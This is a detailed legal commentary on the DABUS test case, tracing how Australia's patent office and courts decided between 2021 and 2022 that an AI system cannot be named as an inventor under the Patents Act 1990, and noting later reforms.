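# Matthew Rimmer on the DABUS litigation and AI inventorship in Australian patent law

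## Matthew Rimmer, the DABUS application and Australia's rules on inventors

The DABUS litigation was a test case on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be an inventor under Australian patent law. Stephen Thaler, an AI developer, applied for a patent and named DABUS, a neural-network system he had built, as the inventor. The name stands for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. Australia's patent office rejected the application in February 2021. A Federal Court judge ruled in Thaler's favour that July, but five judges of the same court reversed the ruling in April 2022, and the High Court, the country's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal.

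Matthew Rimmer is Professor in Intellectual Property and Innovation Law at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, where he has worked since 2015. His early patent research was about living things. His page on Bepress, an online archive of academic work, lists grants to study plant breeders' rights and, from 2003 to 2005, gene patents. In 2008 he published *Intellectual Property and Biotechnology: Biological Inventions*. He has since taken up 3D printing, and edited a collection on it with Dinusha Mendis and Mark Lemley in 2019. He has also long studied access to essential medicines. In 2017 his research program at QUT co-hosted a forum on the subject, which is described on Infojustice's *Matthew Rimmer* page.

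Rimmer's profiles suggest that he is a patent scholar with a long record on new technologies, for whom AI was one interest among many. His QUT profile lists current research on "the regulation of robotics and artificial intelligence", alongside 3D printing and public health. The same biography accompanied Onalytica's *Interview with Matthew Rimmer* (2021), which was about 3D printing and came out on 14 July, about two weeks before the first Australian court ruling on DABUS. A later profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, omits robotics and AI from his current projects and lists the right to repair, greenwashing and tobacco policy instead.

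### What a patent gives, and why the inventor's name matters

A patent gives its holder, the patentee, the exclusive right to exploit an invention and to authorise others to exploit it. These rights are personal property under the federal Patents Act 1990 (Cth), and the patentee can assign them to someone else in writing. Allsop, Nicholas and colleagues (2022), in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler [2022] FCAFC 62*, set out the Act's scheme when they decided the appeal.

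The patentee need not be the inventor. As the law professor Ryan Abbott pointed out in an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization, businesses own most patents, often because the inventor was an employee or signed the rights over. One reason to name the inventor in an application, according to Abbott (2019), is that a researcher whose employer takes the patent still gets public recognition for the work.

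The other reason is title, which mattered most in the Australian case. A company's right to a patent ordinarily comes from the person who devised the invention, so an application that names the wrong person may lead to the wrong owner. Anyone may oppose a grant, or later ask a court to revoke the patent, on the ground that the patentee is not entitled to it. IPwars' *Artificial intelligences and inventions Down Under* (2021) gives this risk as the reason for identifying inventors correctly. The Commissioner of Patents, who administers applications within IP Australia, similarly argued on appeal that the naming rule exists so that applicants show their entitlement.

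### DABUS and the Artificial Inventor Project

Thaler's application was one of a worldwide set that the Artificial Inventor Project filed and litigated with lawyers working for free. Abbott, of the University of Surrey in England, leads the project, and its *Team* list includes Richard Hamer of the law firm Allens for Australia. The project grew out of Abbott's scholarship, some of which is on its *Resources* page. He argued that patents on AI-generated inventions, meaning inventions with no human inventor, would encourage people to build and use inventive machines. He also argued that naming the machine as the inventor would stop people from claiming credit for work they had not done. Under his proposal, the patent would go to the AI system's owner, not to the system itself.

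The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page explains that the team began in the United Kingdom in 2018 because the office there can examine the substance of an application before considering formalities such as inventorship. The team named DABUS as inventor only after both inventions had passed a preliminary check for novelty, inventive step (they were not obvious to a skilled person in the field) and usefulness. Any later refusal would then depend almost entirely on the inventor's identity, which made the applications suitable as a test case. The team eventually took them to 18 jurisdictions.

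Mark Summerfield, an Australian patent attorney who followed the case closely on his blog, Patentology (2020), called Abbott the "real driving force" behind the plan and thought it misconceived. In his view, it was wasting the time of patent offices and courts on an argument for which Abbott had no evidence.

Thaler began experimenting with DABUS in 2008, according to a note by another Australian patent attorney, *What do an AI machine and a monkey have in common?* (McFadzean, 2021). Its predecessors paired two artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. One network was disturbed at random to produce candidate ideas, and the other scored them for novelty and usefulness and fed the scores back. DABUS extends the design to many networks, each representing a single verbal or visual concept. Justice Beach's judgment at first instance, the Federal Court of Australia's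 *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents [2021] FCA 879* (2021), describes the process fairly fully, based on what Thaler had told the court.

Training began with human help. Individual networks learned clusters of related words, such as "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital" for the concept of money, while others learned images. The networks then linked up, first in pairs and threes and later in longer chains. For a time, people approved or rejected the system's combinations, and then it ran on its own. Random disturbances to the connections produced new chains, and the system flagged as novel those that differed from what it had encountered before. Some networks, called "hot buttons", represented important outcomes such as pleasure. When a novel chain included one of these, the disturbances stopped and the system stored the chain in memory. A "witness" network recorded such chains and could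 report them in ordinary language.

The application included two ideas from this process. The first is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, with each pit on one side forming a bulge on the other. The bulges let several containers lock together, and the shape is also meant to improve grip and heat transfer. The second is a beacon for attracting attention, for example in an emergency. Its light flashes about four times a second in an irregular fractal rhythm that Thaler calls a "neural flame". The rhythm is meant to stand out to people and to machines that detect anomalies.

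No Australian tribunal tested how far DABUS really devised these things. The parties agreed, for the purposes of the court case, that the alleged invention was the output of DABUS and that Thaler was not its inventor, so the court decided a question of law on assumed facts. Allsop and colleagues later noted that most of Justice Beach's technical account had never been in evidence. Justice Beach accepted the account only "for present purposes". Thaler claimed that the system was fully autonomous, but Justice Beach would have called it semi-autonomous, which seems fair given the human part in its training. Summerfield went further and doubted that any machine could yet invent. If he is right, the DABUS inventions have a human inventor whom nobody has named.

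### Application 2019363177

Thaler filed the combined application on 17 September 2019 under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an applicant file once internationally and then pursue the application country by country. Its title was "Food container and devices and methods for attracting enhanced attention". He named DABUS as the inventor and stated that an artificial intelligence had generated the invention autonomously. On 9 September 2020 the application entered the Australian national phase, in which IP Australia processes it under local law, and received the number 2019363177.

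The DABUS application immediately met a problem under regulation 3.2C of the Patents Regulations 1991 (Cth), a formalities check for international applications. Under paragraph (2)(aa), the applicant must supply "the name of the inventor" whose invention the application covers. If something is missing, the Commissioner may direct the applicant to supply it, and the application lapses if the applicant does not comply within two months. The rule dates only from 2015. As Justice Beach observed, applicants have no express duty to name the inventor in a purely domestic application, although the standard forms have a field for it.

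IP Australia told Thaler's attorneys that it understood inventors to be natural persons, so in its view he had not named an inventor. He had until 21 November 2020 to name a human or explain why DABUS qualified as an inventor.

The regulation contains no definition of "inventor", and neither does the Act. Both sides therefore turned to section 15(1) of the Act, on who may receive a patent. It opens with the words "a patent for an invention may only be granted to a person who", and four alternatives follow:

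- (a) is the inventor;
- (b) would be entitled, once the patent was granted, to have it assigned to them, as an employer may be;
- (c) "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or from someone in class (b);
- (d) is the legal representative of a dead person who belonged to one of the other classes.

"Person" here means a legal person, which is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights, including a company. DABUS is neither a natural nor a legal person, and Thaler never claimed that it was. He also did not claim to be the inventor himself. Class (a) was therefore ruled out, and class (d) did not apply because nobody had died.

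Thaler's attorneys replied on 19 November that a machine could be an inventor because the Act did not define the term, and that Thaler qualified under class (c). IP Australia answered six days later that DABUS did not seem able to sign an assignment and had no contract of employment. It also suggested another argument Thaler might make. Under the previous statute, the Patents Act 1952, an inventor could communicate an invention to somebody else for the purpose of obtaining a patent, and that "communicatee" could apply. IP Australia suggested that Thaler might be the communicatee of DABUS. Patentology's *DABUS Down Under* (2020) found it somewhat mysterious that the office would make such a suggestion. Thaler's attorneys did not adopt the argument, and on 9 December they rested his claim on ownership alone, arguing that he owned DABUS and therefore its output, just as the owner of a fruit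 tree owns its fruit.

### The Deputy Commissioner's refusal

Dr S. D. Barker, the Deputy Commissioner of Patents, decided *Stephen L. Thaler* [2021] APO 5 on 9 February 2021. He began with the ordinary meaning of "inventor", writing that any standard dictionary defines it as a person who invents, and that when the Act came into operation in 1991 nobody would have doubted that inventors were human and machines were their tools. But he did not rest the refusal on this. He accepted that machines could now do far more and that one might reasonably argue that some could invent, and he had no evidence on whether the word's present-day meaning had changed to match. He therefore asked whether treating a machine as an inventor would fit the rest of the Act, especially section 15.

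Barker thought it would not. On his reading of the section, the right to a patent starts with the inventor, and an inventor who has not passed it on becomes the patentee. That suggested that an inventor must be a person. An English judge had read the corresponding British provisions in much the same way the year before, in Thaler's parallel case. Summerfield, in Patentology's *DABUS Denied Down Under* (2021), would have stopped there, but Barker went on to consider whether anybody could qualify for the patent if DABUS were the inventor.

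Thaler's claim under class (b) failed because the law does not recognise any capacity in a machine to assign property. On class (c), Barker drew a rule from a 2006 appeal decision, *JMVB Enterprises v Camoflag*, that a person can derive title in many ways but must always derive it *from the inventor*. Thaler had invoked two old doctrines of property law: accession, by which the owner of a thing owns what it produces, and first possession, by which whoever takes hold of an ownerless thing owns it. Barker was willing to suppose that such principles might settle who owns an invention made by a machine, but he objected that under either doctrine ownership arises directly in the new owner and does not pass from the machine. Summerfield found this persuasive and gave the example of his own lime tree. He owns its limes, but he thought it would be odd to say that he derives title to them from the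 tree, which never had title to them.

Barker also dealt with the communicatee theory, though Thaler had not argued it. He thought a machine could not have a beneficial interest in any property, so its owner could not hold an invention on its behalf.

Summerfield found an uncomfortable precedent for claiming inventions through ownership of the inventor. Before the American Civil War, some slave-owners, including Jefferson Davis, wanted patents in their own names for what enslaved people had invented. In 1857 the US Commissioner of Patents refused, because enslaved people had no legal standing and could not swear the inventor's oath. Summerfield said he did not equate a computer with a human being in bondage. In both cases, though, an owner tries to take title from someone or something that the law does not allow to hold it.

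Barker concluded that section 15(1) was clear but "not capable of sensible operation" with a machine as inventor, because no one could then receive the patent. He found no ambiguity, so he saw no need to consult section 2A, which says the Act's object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation. Justice Beach later called it a mistake not to consult that section.

Barker's reasoning had a gap that mattered later. He showed, at most, that nobody could take a patent on an invention by DABUS. It does not follow directly that DABUS did not invent it, or that naming DABUS as the inventor on the form was wrong. To reach those conclusions, he had to assume that the Act does not allow for an inventor from whom no one can take title. That is a plausible reading of a statute about granting patents, but Thaler's lawyers could attack it.

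As a result, an invention might be new, useful and far from obvious and still be unpatentable because it had no human inventor. Summerfield added that an applicant who hid the machine's role would still have no valid title. Barker held that Thaler could not correct the defect, and the application lapsed without reaching substantive examination in Australia. The law firm Corrs (2021) reported that on 9 March 2021 Thaler asked the Federal Court to review the decision.

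## Justice Beach's 2021 ruling that an AI system can be an inventor

Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia heard Thaler's challenge on 2 July 2021 and gave judgment four weeks later. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), he held that an AI system can be an inventor under the Patents Act, so the Deputy Commissioner had been wrong to treat the application as lapsed. In *World first*, Thaler's solicitors Hamer, John and Moloney (2021) called the ruling the first court decision anywhere in favour of naming AI systems as inventors.

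Justice Beach decided only that being a machine did not rule DABUS out as an inventor. He thought it unnecessary at that stage to consider whether DABUS really was the inventor. The application had only reached the formalities check, where the sole dispute was over the inventor's name. No Australian examiner had considered whether the food container or the beacon was new or inventive, and Thaler left court without a patent.

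Justice Beach summarised his reasons in three points: the word "inventor" can describe a thing as well as a person, some patentable inventions have no human inventor, and nothing in the Act requires a different conclusion.

### The word "inventor"

The Act does not define "inventor", so the word has its ordinary meaning. Justice Beach began by noting that "inventor" is an agent noun, formed by adding "-or" or "-er" to a verb to name the person or thing that performs the action. His other examples included "computer", "distributor", "lawnmower" and "dishwasher". He reasoned that since an agent can be a person or a machine, a machine that invents can be an inventor.

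The Commissioner's counsel relied on the Macquarie Dictionary, which defines an inventor as "someone who invents". He also tried to use the "computer" example in the Commissioner's favour, arguing that dictionaries define a computer as either a person or a machine that calculates, whereas "inventor" had acquired no such second meaning.

Justice Beach found this use of dictionaries "problematic to say the least". Some dictionaries define "inventor" simply as the noun for "invent", without specifying who or what does the inventing. Definitions also give examples of how people use a word without excluding other uses. Lexicographers work from past usage, so they had no reason to write "something that invents" until such a thing existed. "Computer", for example, meant a person who computes, and came to mean a machine only after machines could do the computing. Justice Beach wanted to look past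 "old millennium usages" to the underlying idea, and asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?"

This answers the dictionary argument well, but it shows only that English allows for a machine inventor. "Licensor" is an agent noun too, as Eva Janečková pointed out in Oxford Law Blogs' *AI as an Inventor* (2021), and nobody would infer that a machine can grant a licence. Whether Parliament's "inventor" includes machines must depend on the rest of the statute and its purpose.

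### Inventions without a human inventor

Justice Beach thought that insisting on a human inventor ignored reality, because machines had been producing patentable results, autonomously or semi-autonomously, "for some time now". His main example was drug research, which he described at length, drawing on a 2020 report to the European Commission. One algorithm, BANDIT, predicts which molecules in the body a prospective drug will act on. Other machine-learning models had identified new antibiotic substances. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, including those of the virus that causes COVID-19. He concluded that a narrow view of "inventor" would inhibit innovation in every science that uses such systems.

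Justice Beach's examples show programs that narrow a search or predict a property, often for researchers who then run the tests. He did not identify a drug without a human inventor, so the examples do not establish that machines already invent. The report's legal researchers, Bernt Hugenholtz, João Pedro Quintais and Daniel Gervais, had assumed that fully autonomous invention did not exist and would not for the foreseeable future. Wolters Kluwer's *Trends And Developments In Artificial Intelligence* explains that they regarded AI systems primarily as tools in human hands. IViR's *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from their research institute, reports that they saw a need for only limited changes to European law. Justice Beach used the report for its science and was free to draw his own legal conclusions, but it is an awkward source for the claim that machines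 already invent. Allsop and colleagues noted on appeal that neither party had put the material in evidence.

His treatment of DABUS has a similar weakness. To show that such a system is more than a "brute force computational tool", he asked readers to assume that it sets its own goal, chooses freely among ways to reach it and finds its own data. The blog IPwars (2021) asked whether these were findings based on Thaler's evidence or assumptions. They read like assumptions, and they go beyond the account of DABUS he had accepted earlier in the judgment, in which people supplied the training concepts and the "hot buttons" were predetermined. Even granting them all, he concluded only that the system was "at least" semi-autonomous.

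The agreed facts mattered more than any of this. They ruled out Thaler as the inventor, and nobody proposed another human, so either DABUS was the inventor or no one was. Justice Beach asked whether the inventor in such cases might be the programmer, owner, operator, trainer or data supplier, and answered, "In some cases it may be none of the above". But neither party argued about whether this was one of those cases, and the Full Court later treated the question as undecided.

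### The object of promoting innovation

If no human had invented the container, the Commissioner's position meant that nobody could patent it, however new and inventive it was. Justice Beach tested that result against section 2A, which states the Act's object and which he thought a court should always consider. In his view, recognising machine inventors would encourage computer scientists to build creative machines and give the machines' owners a reason to publish inventions they might otherwise keep as trade secrets.

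Justice Beach borrowed an example from Abbott in which someone asks an AI system for an iPhone battery with twice the usual life, and the system returns a finished design. If only humans can be inventors, the first person to recognise the design's value might claim to have invented it, and that person could be an intern at the company or a visitor to someone's home. Justice Beach thought this would be an odd outcome. It is probably the best policy argument in the judgment, because it shows how a rule meant to protect human inventors could reward someone who had invented nothing.

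He was less convincing about the fear that machines would swamp the patent system with applications. He answered that only a legal person can apply for or hold a patent, so a person would always have ultimate control. This requirement identifies who would be responsible for a flood of applications, but it would not prevent one, since a single company could file as many as it could pay for.

The second sentence of section 2A requires the patent system to balance the interests of those who make, own and use technology with those of the wider public. The Commissioner relied on this sentence. Justice Beach quoted it but reasoned almost entirely from the first sentence, which concerns innovation. Whether patents on AI-generated inventions would increase innovation is an empirical question, and he had Abbott's scholarship on it but no evidence from the parties. Summerfield had already made much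 the same complaint about the whole test case.

### The rest of the Act

No provision expressly excludes a machine inventor, and Justice Beach was unwilling to imply an exclusion. He cited a High Court principle against reading limits into a statutory definition unless the text or context clearly requires them. The principle does not quite fit here, because "inventor" has no statutory definition.

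The Commissioner had compared patents with copyright, which originates in human intellectual effort. Justice Beach found the comparison unhelpful because copyright law requires a human author and he saw no equivalent rule for patents. He considered the Act to be "really concerned" with inventive step. Under section 7(2), this depends on whether the invention would have been obvious to a hypothetical skilled person, given what was already known, regardless of the inventor's own thoughts. An examiner could therefore compare the container with earlier containers without knowing who or what had designed it. Justice Beach acknowledged that the standard might rise if the skilled person came to have AI tools, but thought this would only make the remaining inventive steps more likely to come from machines.

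Justice Beach also relied on the history of the statutory terms. "Inventor" and "manner of manufacture", the test for what kinds of thing a patent can cover, both come from the English Statute of Monopolies of the 1620s. Courts have widened "manner of manufacture" as technology has changed, and he saw little sense in letting one term evolve but not the other. He cited *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics* (2015) as authority, although in that case the High Court rejected claims to isolated gene sequences.

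Some provisions were harder to reconcile with an AI inventor. Section 182 bars patent office staff from dealing in patents but exempts "the inventor", which implies that the inventor is a person. Section 172(1) allows "an inventor, or an inventor's successor in title" to assign an invention to the Commonwealth. Justice Beach conceded that if a successor must follow someone who held title, the phrase might imply that every inventor is a person. He avoided this implication by reading "successor in title" to include someone who takes an invention from an inventor that never had title. That is a strained reading of "successor", but he needed it because his account of Thaler's own rights depended on the same idea.

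### Who could own the food container

Barker had reasoned that DABUS could not be an inventor because nobody could receive a patent for its invention. Justice Beach separated the question of who can invent from the question of who can receive a patent, and his conclusion depends on this step more than on any other. In his view, section 15(1) lists who may receive a patent and does not define "inventor". He called it "a fallacy" to argue that because only a person can own an invention, only a person can make one.

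On the agreed facts, the food container's design came from DABUS. Only "a person" can apply for a patent under section 29 or become the patentee under section 15(1), so DABUS can do neither. It also cannot own the design or assign it to anyone. In Justice Beach's view, DABUS can still be the inventor, but the patent must go to someone else.

The formalities check required only a name, so Justice Beach did not need to consider whether Thaler qualified for a patent under section 15. But the Commissioner had argued that reviving the application might be futile, because an examiner would still have to check it against that section. Beach therefore considered how Thaler might qualify. He thought Thaler could in principle do so under class (c), for a person who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", and possibly under class (b), for a person entitled to have the patent assigned to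 them.

The argument under class (c) starts with Thaler's ownership of the copyright in DABUS's source code and the computer on which it ran. When DABUS produced the container design, Thaler gained possession of it at once, and no one had published it. Possession, combined with ownership and control of the machine, gave him title, much as a farmer owns a crop or the young of an animal. Because he had obtained the design from DABUS, he had also derived his title from the inventor. Justice Beach supported this broad reading of "derive" with tax cases in which judges had taken it to mean "obtained" or "got". Title could begin with Thaler without DABUS ever owning anything, because on this reading "from" refers to a source and not to a previous owner.

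Barker had objected that such ownership does not pass from the machine. Justice Beach called that view too narrow, but he did not really remove the difficulty. The statute requires title derived from the inventor, and although Thaler got the design from DABUS, his title, on this account, came from the law of property and his ownership of the machine. The 2006 appeal decision in *JMVB* was a further obstacle, because it held that merely receiving an invention from someone does not confer title. Justice Beach answered that *JMVB* concerned only human inventors, and that Thaler had more than a bare communication, since he controlled both the machine and its output.

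The argument under class (b) relies on a hypothetical in which a rival steals the container design and applies for a patent. Thaler could demand that the rival assign the patent to him, which would make him a person "entitled to have the patent assigned". The assignment would come from the rival, so it would not matter that DABUS cannot assign anything. This is ingenious, but Thaler could defeat the rival only if he already had a right to the design, and the argument for that right again depends on his owning DABUS.

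Thaler's position was also unusually simple because he owned, programmed and operated DABUS. If a packaging company had rented the system and trained it on its own data, both the company and Thaler might have claimed title to the container invention. Justice Beach listed the possible claimants without ranking them. He described Thaler's title as only "prima facie", which left it open to challenge if the application ever came close to being granted.

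### The order and the appeal

Justice Beach set aside the decision that the application had lapsed, along with Barker's ruling that section 15(1) is inconsistent with an AI inventor. He sent the application back to the Deputy Commissioner to decide the formalities and examine it in accordance with the judge's reasons. If the naming regulation had required a human inventor, he would have read it as requiring "the name of a human inventor (if applicable)", to keep it within the Act. He made no order for costs, which the parties had agreed to in advance because the issue was important.

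The Commissioner appealed to the Full Court on 27 August 2021, and IP Australia announced the appeal three days later, according to Managing IP's *IP Australia appeals seminal AI inventorship ruling* (2021). She needed the court's permission, which IPwars did not expect to be much of an obstacle because the ruling was so novel. Hamer told Brookes, in *Ruling recognising AI as inventor appealed by Australian Government*, that the ruling was strong and that he hoped the court would uphold it. The Commissioner said the legislation "is incompatible with permitting an AI to be an inventor" and considered the issue one of public importance. IP Australia stressed that the appeal concerned the law as it stood and was not a government position on whether AI should ever count as an inventor.

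## The 2022 reversal, the High Court's refusal and the law since

The Full Court of the Federal Court heard the Commissioner's appeal on 9 February 2022. Five judges, including Chief Justice James Allsop, sat instead of the usual three, which Patentology's *Australian Appeals Court Seems Sceptical of Push to Name DABUS ‘AI’* (2022) called notable. On 13 April the court unanimously reversed Justice Beach's decision. It held that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patents Act and reinstated the Deputy Commissioner's decision, so Thaler's application had lapsed.

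The Commissioner had argued that Justice Beach misread the law and made factual findings without evidence. The first ground succeeded, so Allsop and colleagues did not decide the second. They also answered Beach's complaint that the Deputy Commissioner had used a formalities check to keep the application from being examined. In their view, an applicant who names something that cannot legally be an inventor has not complied, and the Commissioner must treat the application as lapsed.

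### Section 15(1) as a chain

Justice Beach had treated the four classes in section 15(1) as separate alternatives, so Thaler could qualify under class (b) or (c) even if nobody qualified under class (a). The Full Court read the subsection as starting with the inventor in class (a), from whom everyone in the other classes must get their right, directly or through someone else.

In class (a), the judges took "a person" to mean a human being, which excludes DABUS as the inventor of the food container. Class (b) depends on an assignment, and the judges concluded that the inventor in class (a) must make the first one, because something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. Class (c) covers someone who derives title "from the inventor". The judges doubted that Parliament meant "inventor" to have one meaning in class (a) and another in class (c), so Thaler needed a human inventor here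 too, and had none.

On this reading, the judges did not need to refute Justice Beach's argument from property law. They said it was "not to the point" that Thaler might have rights to what DABUS produced. He might own the container design as a farmer owns a crop and still have no claim to a patent, because he would not be claiming through a human inventor. The same point answers Beach's example of a rival who steals the design, although the judges did not discuss it in their own reasoning. Thaler might be able to recover the design from the thief, but he would still have no human inventor through whom to claim a patent.

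The argument from consistent wording is strong for "inventor" but weaker for "person". The words "a person who" open the subsection and govern all four classes. In classes (b) and (c) they must include companies, yet the judges confined them to humans in class (a). They expressly disagreed with the Deputy Commissioner, who had given "person" its usual extended meaning throughout. If only a human can satisfy class (a) because a company cannot devise anything, the limit comes from the word "inventor", whose meaning was the point in dispute. The text supports the Commissioner's position but does not quite settle the matter, which is why the history was so important.

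### The "actual inventor" in earlier statutes

The Patents Act defines "invention" by reference to section 6 of the Statute of Monopolies, so the judges began there. That section allowed 14-year patents for the "true and first Inventor" of a new manufacture. In an 1835 English case, Chief Justice Tindal explained that a patent rewarded the inventor's ingenuity as well as the benefit to the public. Someone who took the idea from another person or a book was therefore not the true inventor, even if the public first learned of it from him.

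In one old exception, English courts counted a person who brought an invention into the country from abroad as its "true and first inventor". Allsop and colleagues explained this as a reward for a comparable service, because foreign travel was then dangerous, and noted that the extended meaning no longer applied under later statutes. The exception gives Justice Beach a little support, since it shows that courts once stretched "inventor" well beyond the person who devised the invention. But the importer, unlike DABUS, was a person who could hold the patent.

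Australia's own statutes of 1903 and 1952 referred to the "actual inventor". Under the 1903 Act, the people who could apply for a patent included:

- the actual inventor;
- the inventor's assignee, agent, attorney or nominee;
- the legal representative of an actual inventor who had died;
- someone to whom an actual inventor living outside Australia had communicated the invention.

The 1952 list was similar. The judges reasoned that, under these provisions, an actual inventor could apply for a patent, assign rights, live abroad, or die and leave a legal representative. They concluded that only someone with legal personality could fit that description. This shows only that the inventor had to be a legal person. The further conclusion that the inventor had to be human rests on the idea that patents reward ingenuity, and on the references to death.

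They also quoted *Dunlop v Cooper*, a 1908 High Court case. Chief Justice Griffith said in it that an applicant must have made an invention before he could describe it, and that someone who had not yet conceived the idea was not "in possession of the invention". The Commissioner used this to challenge Justice Beach's reliance on Thaler's possession of the design as a source of title. She submitted that possession in patent law meant having conceived the invention, and was not a property right.

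The 1990 Act dropped the word "actual", but the judges did not think Parliament had meant to change anything. The Act was largely based on a 1984 advisory committee report, which had not recommended any change in the inventor's role, and the government's explanatory memorandum described a patent as going to the inventor or to someone deriving rights from the inventor. This is good evidence that the chain of title survived the 1990 reform, but weaker evidence on whether a machine can be an inventor, a question that probably did not occur to anyone involved. The judges accepted that patent law had not addressed it at any time since 1624.

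Allsop and colleagues were similarly careful with the modern cases on inventorship, which mostly concern disputes among colleagues or business partners. In those cases, the inventor is whoever materially contributes to the "inventive concept", and a person has a claim if the final concept would not have come about without them. The judges said only that these decisions assumed an invention came from a human mind, and did not read the word "person" in them as a ruling that inventors must be human.

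They found the same assumption in *D'Arcy v Myriad Genetics*, the gene-patent case that Justice Beach had cited to show that patent concepts evolve. The High Court majority had said that an invention must be "brought about by human action". The case is an imperfect fit for both uses, because the High Court was distinguishing things that people make from genetic information that they merely discern, and no machine was involved. Allsop and colleagues acknowledged that the context was different.

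No single item in this history is conclusive, but together they make Justice Beach's reading hard to defend. Under that reading, a right to a patent could start with something that could not hold or pass on rights, and the judges found nothing like that in four centuries of patent law.

### The policy questions and the missing human inventor

The judges assumed that Thaler had filed his application to provoke debate. They thought the debate worthwhile, but said it had clouded the "prosaic" question of what section 15 and the naming rule meant. They then listed some of the questions that they were not answering:

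- Should the law redefine "inventor" to include an AI system?
- If so, who should receive the patent? The candidates included the owner of the machine, the developer of the software, the owner of the copyright in its code and the person who supplied its data.
- Should the test for inventive step still refer to a hypothetical skilled worker, or should it change, and how?
- What would become of the rule that a court can revoke a patent obtained by false suggestion or misrepresentation?

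The last question concerns a rule from the time when inventors petitioned the Crown in person and a false statement in the petition voided the patent. The judges thought the modern rule still treats the specification, the document describing the invention, as containing the inventor's own representations. It is unclear whose representations they would be if the inventor were a machine.

On the agreed facts, the judges thought someone should attend to these questions "with some urgency". They would not do so themselves, because a court should not choose a policy it thinks desirable and then attribute it to Parliament as the statute's purpose. Justice Beach appeared to them to have done this. The criticism seems fair, at least of his reliance on the Act's object of promoting innovation. Judges might be able to interpret the word "inventor" broadly, but nothing in the Act would help them choose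 between a machine's owner and the person who trained it.

The judges also rejected a premise that had influenced Beach, that nobody could patent an invention devised by an AI system unless the system counted as the inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the judges said that inventorship is a question of law. Nobody had explored whether this application had a human inventor, and the question "remains undecided". They said that if the parties had argued the point, the court might have had to consider, among other things, that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code and paid the running costs. These are odd facts to single out, because under the judges' own test an inventor contributes to the inventive concept, and paying for a computer does not obviously do that. Thaler's part in training DABUS, or in recognising that its output was worth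 patenting, seems to matter more.

### The High Court's refusal

Thaler then sought special leave, the permission needed to appeal to the High Court. Justices Gordon, Edelman and Gleeson heard oral argument on 11 November 2022 and refused leave with costs the same day (*Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* [2022] HCATrans 199). The long extracts from the transcript in Patentology's *DABUS Down* (2022) show how much the agreed facts troubled the judges.

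Sophie Goddard SC, for the Commissioner, argued that Thaler had created a theoretical question himself, and that promoting it around the world did not make it a matter of public importance. But the Commissioner had called the issue one of public importance when she appealed the year before.

Thaler's counsel, David Shavin, wanted the court to decide only whether the Commissioner could reject an application merely because the inventor named on it was not a natural person. Justice Edelman thought the court would first need to know whether a natural person could be the inventor. Without submissions on that, he said, "we are groping in the dark". Justice Gleeson asked who would argue that Thaler was the inventor. Thaler did not want to, and Goddard replied that the Commissioner could not, given the facts agreed from the beginning. Patentology explained that, under the Evidence Act 1995, parties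 cannot bring evidence to contradict or qualify facts they have agreed for a case. The High Court would have had to decide whether an invention can exist without an inventor, and no party would have argued that it cannot.

IPwars' *Thaler (DABUS) is donged Down Under* (2022) quotes another remark by Justice Edelman, that if Thaler really was not the inventor, there was "a significant hole in the operation of section 15", because there could be an invention with no inventor. Justice Beach had worried about much the same gap. Edelman did not say that the court should fill it by recognising a machine as the inventor. A court might instead find that there was a human inventor after all, or leave the gap for Parliament.

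Edelman also said there was an easy way to raise the question, which was for Thaler to name himself as the inventor. If the Commissioner had then rejected the application because DABUS was the real inventor, the dispute would have been about what Thaler and DABUS had each done. Shavin objected that this would encourage an applicant to state something he did not believe. Patentology pointed out that, in practice, the Commissioner would have no reason to doubt Thaler's name unless Thaler disclosed the machine's role. If he did, he might have to prove how the container design came about and how he came to know of it.

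Justice Gordon said the court refused special leave because the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions of principle that Thaler wanted to raise. The refusal ended his case and left the Full Court's ruling in force. It did not mean that the High Court agreed with the ruling, because judges who refuse special leave decide only that their court will not hear the appeal, and what they say during argument is not binding. IPwars called it perhaps surprising that the judges had not relied on the point that an inventor must be human, and said that "some sort of question mark" hung over the Full Court's approach. Dunlop, in *High Court denies special leave in AI inventorship case*, noted that the High Court could still consider the issue in a suitable case.

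Thaler's own solicitors were gloomier in *AI-generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia* (Hamer, John and Moloney, 2022), whose headline adds "for now". The headline is right about inventions that have no human inventor, but neither court decided which products of AI systems those are, or even whether Thaler's container is one of them.

### Australian law since 2022

The human-inventor rule has not changed. IP Australia's patent manual, which guides its examiners, discusses the DABUS decision and states that an application needs a human inventor. Australian officials reported this to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and said the country was still exploring policy on AI and intellectual property.

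There is no sign that Parliament has taken up the Full Court's questions. It did amend the Patents Act through the Regulatory Reform Omnibus Act 2026, which received royal assent on 18 September. According to IP Australia's *Streamlining and simplifying IP Regulation* (2026), the patent change will allow regulations to close a loophole that lets patent attorneys avoid disciplinary action by giving up their registration and later registering again. A consultation paper from March, IP Australia's *Streamlining and simplifying IP regulation* (2026), set out 13 proposals and six issues for further work, ranging from who may sue for infringement to how quickly applicants must answer an examiner. None concerned AI inventors, which is not very surprising because the agency was looking for simple and uncontroversial reforms.

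In July 2026 IP Australia also revised its manual on computer-implemented inventions, after another Full Court decision, *Aristocrat Technologies v Commissioner of Patents* (2025). IP Australia's *Consultation response and updated Patent Manual release* (2026) describes the update. It covers inventions carried out on computers, which is a separate matter from whether a computer can be the inventor.

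A broader review may offer a better opportunity. In a letter on regulatory reform, IP Australia (2025) committed to begin reviewing the patent and trade mark systems by the end of 2026. The review may consider whether to raise the standard for inventive step, and whether "manner of manufacture" is still a suitable test for a digital economy. The Full Court also listed inventive step, but the agency's stated concern is that broad, low-quality patents hold back competition. The letter does not mention AI inventors, though it leaves the review's scope open.

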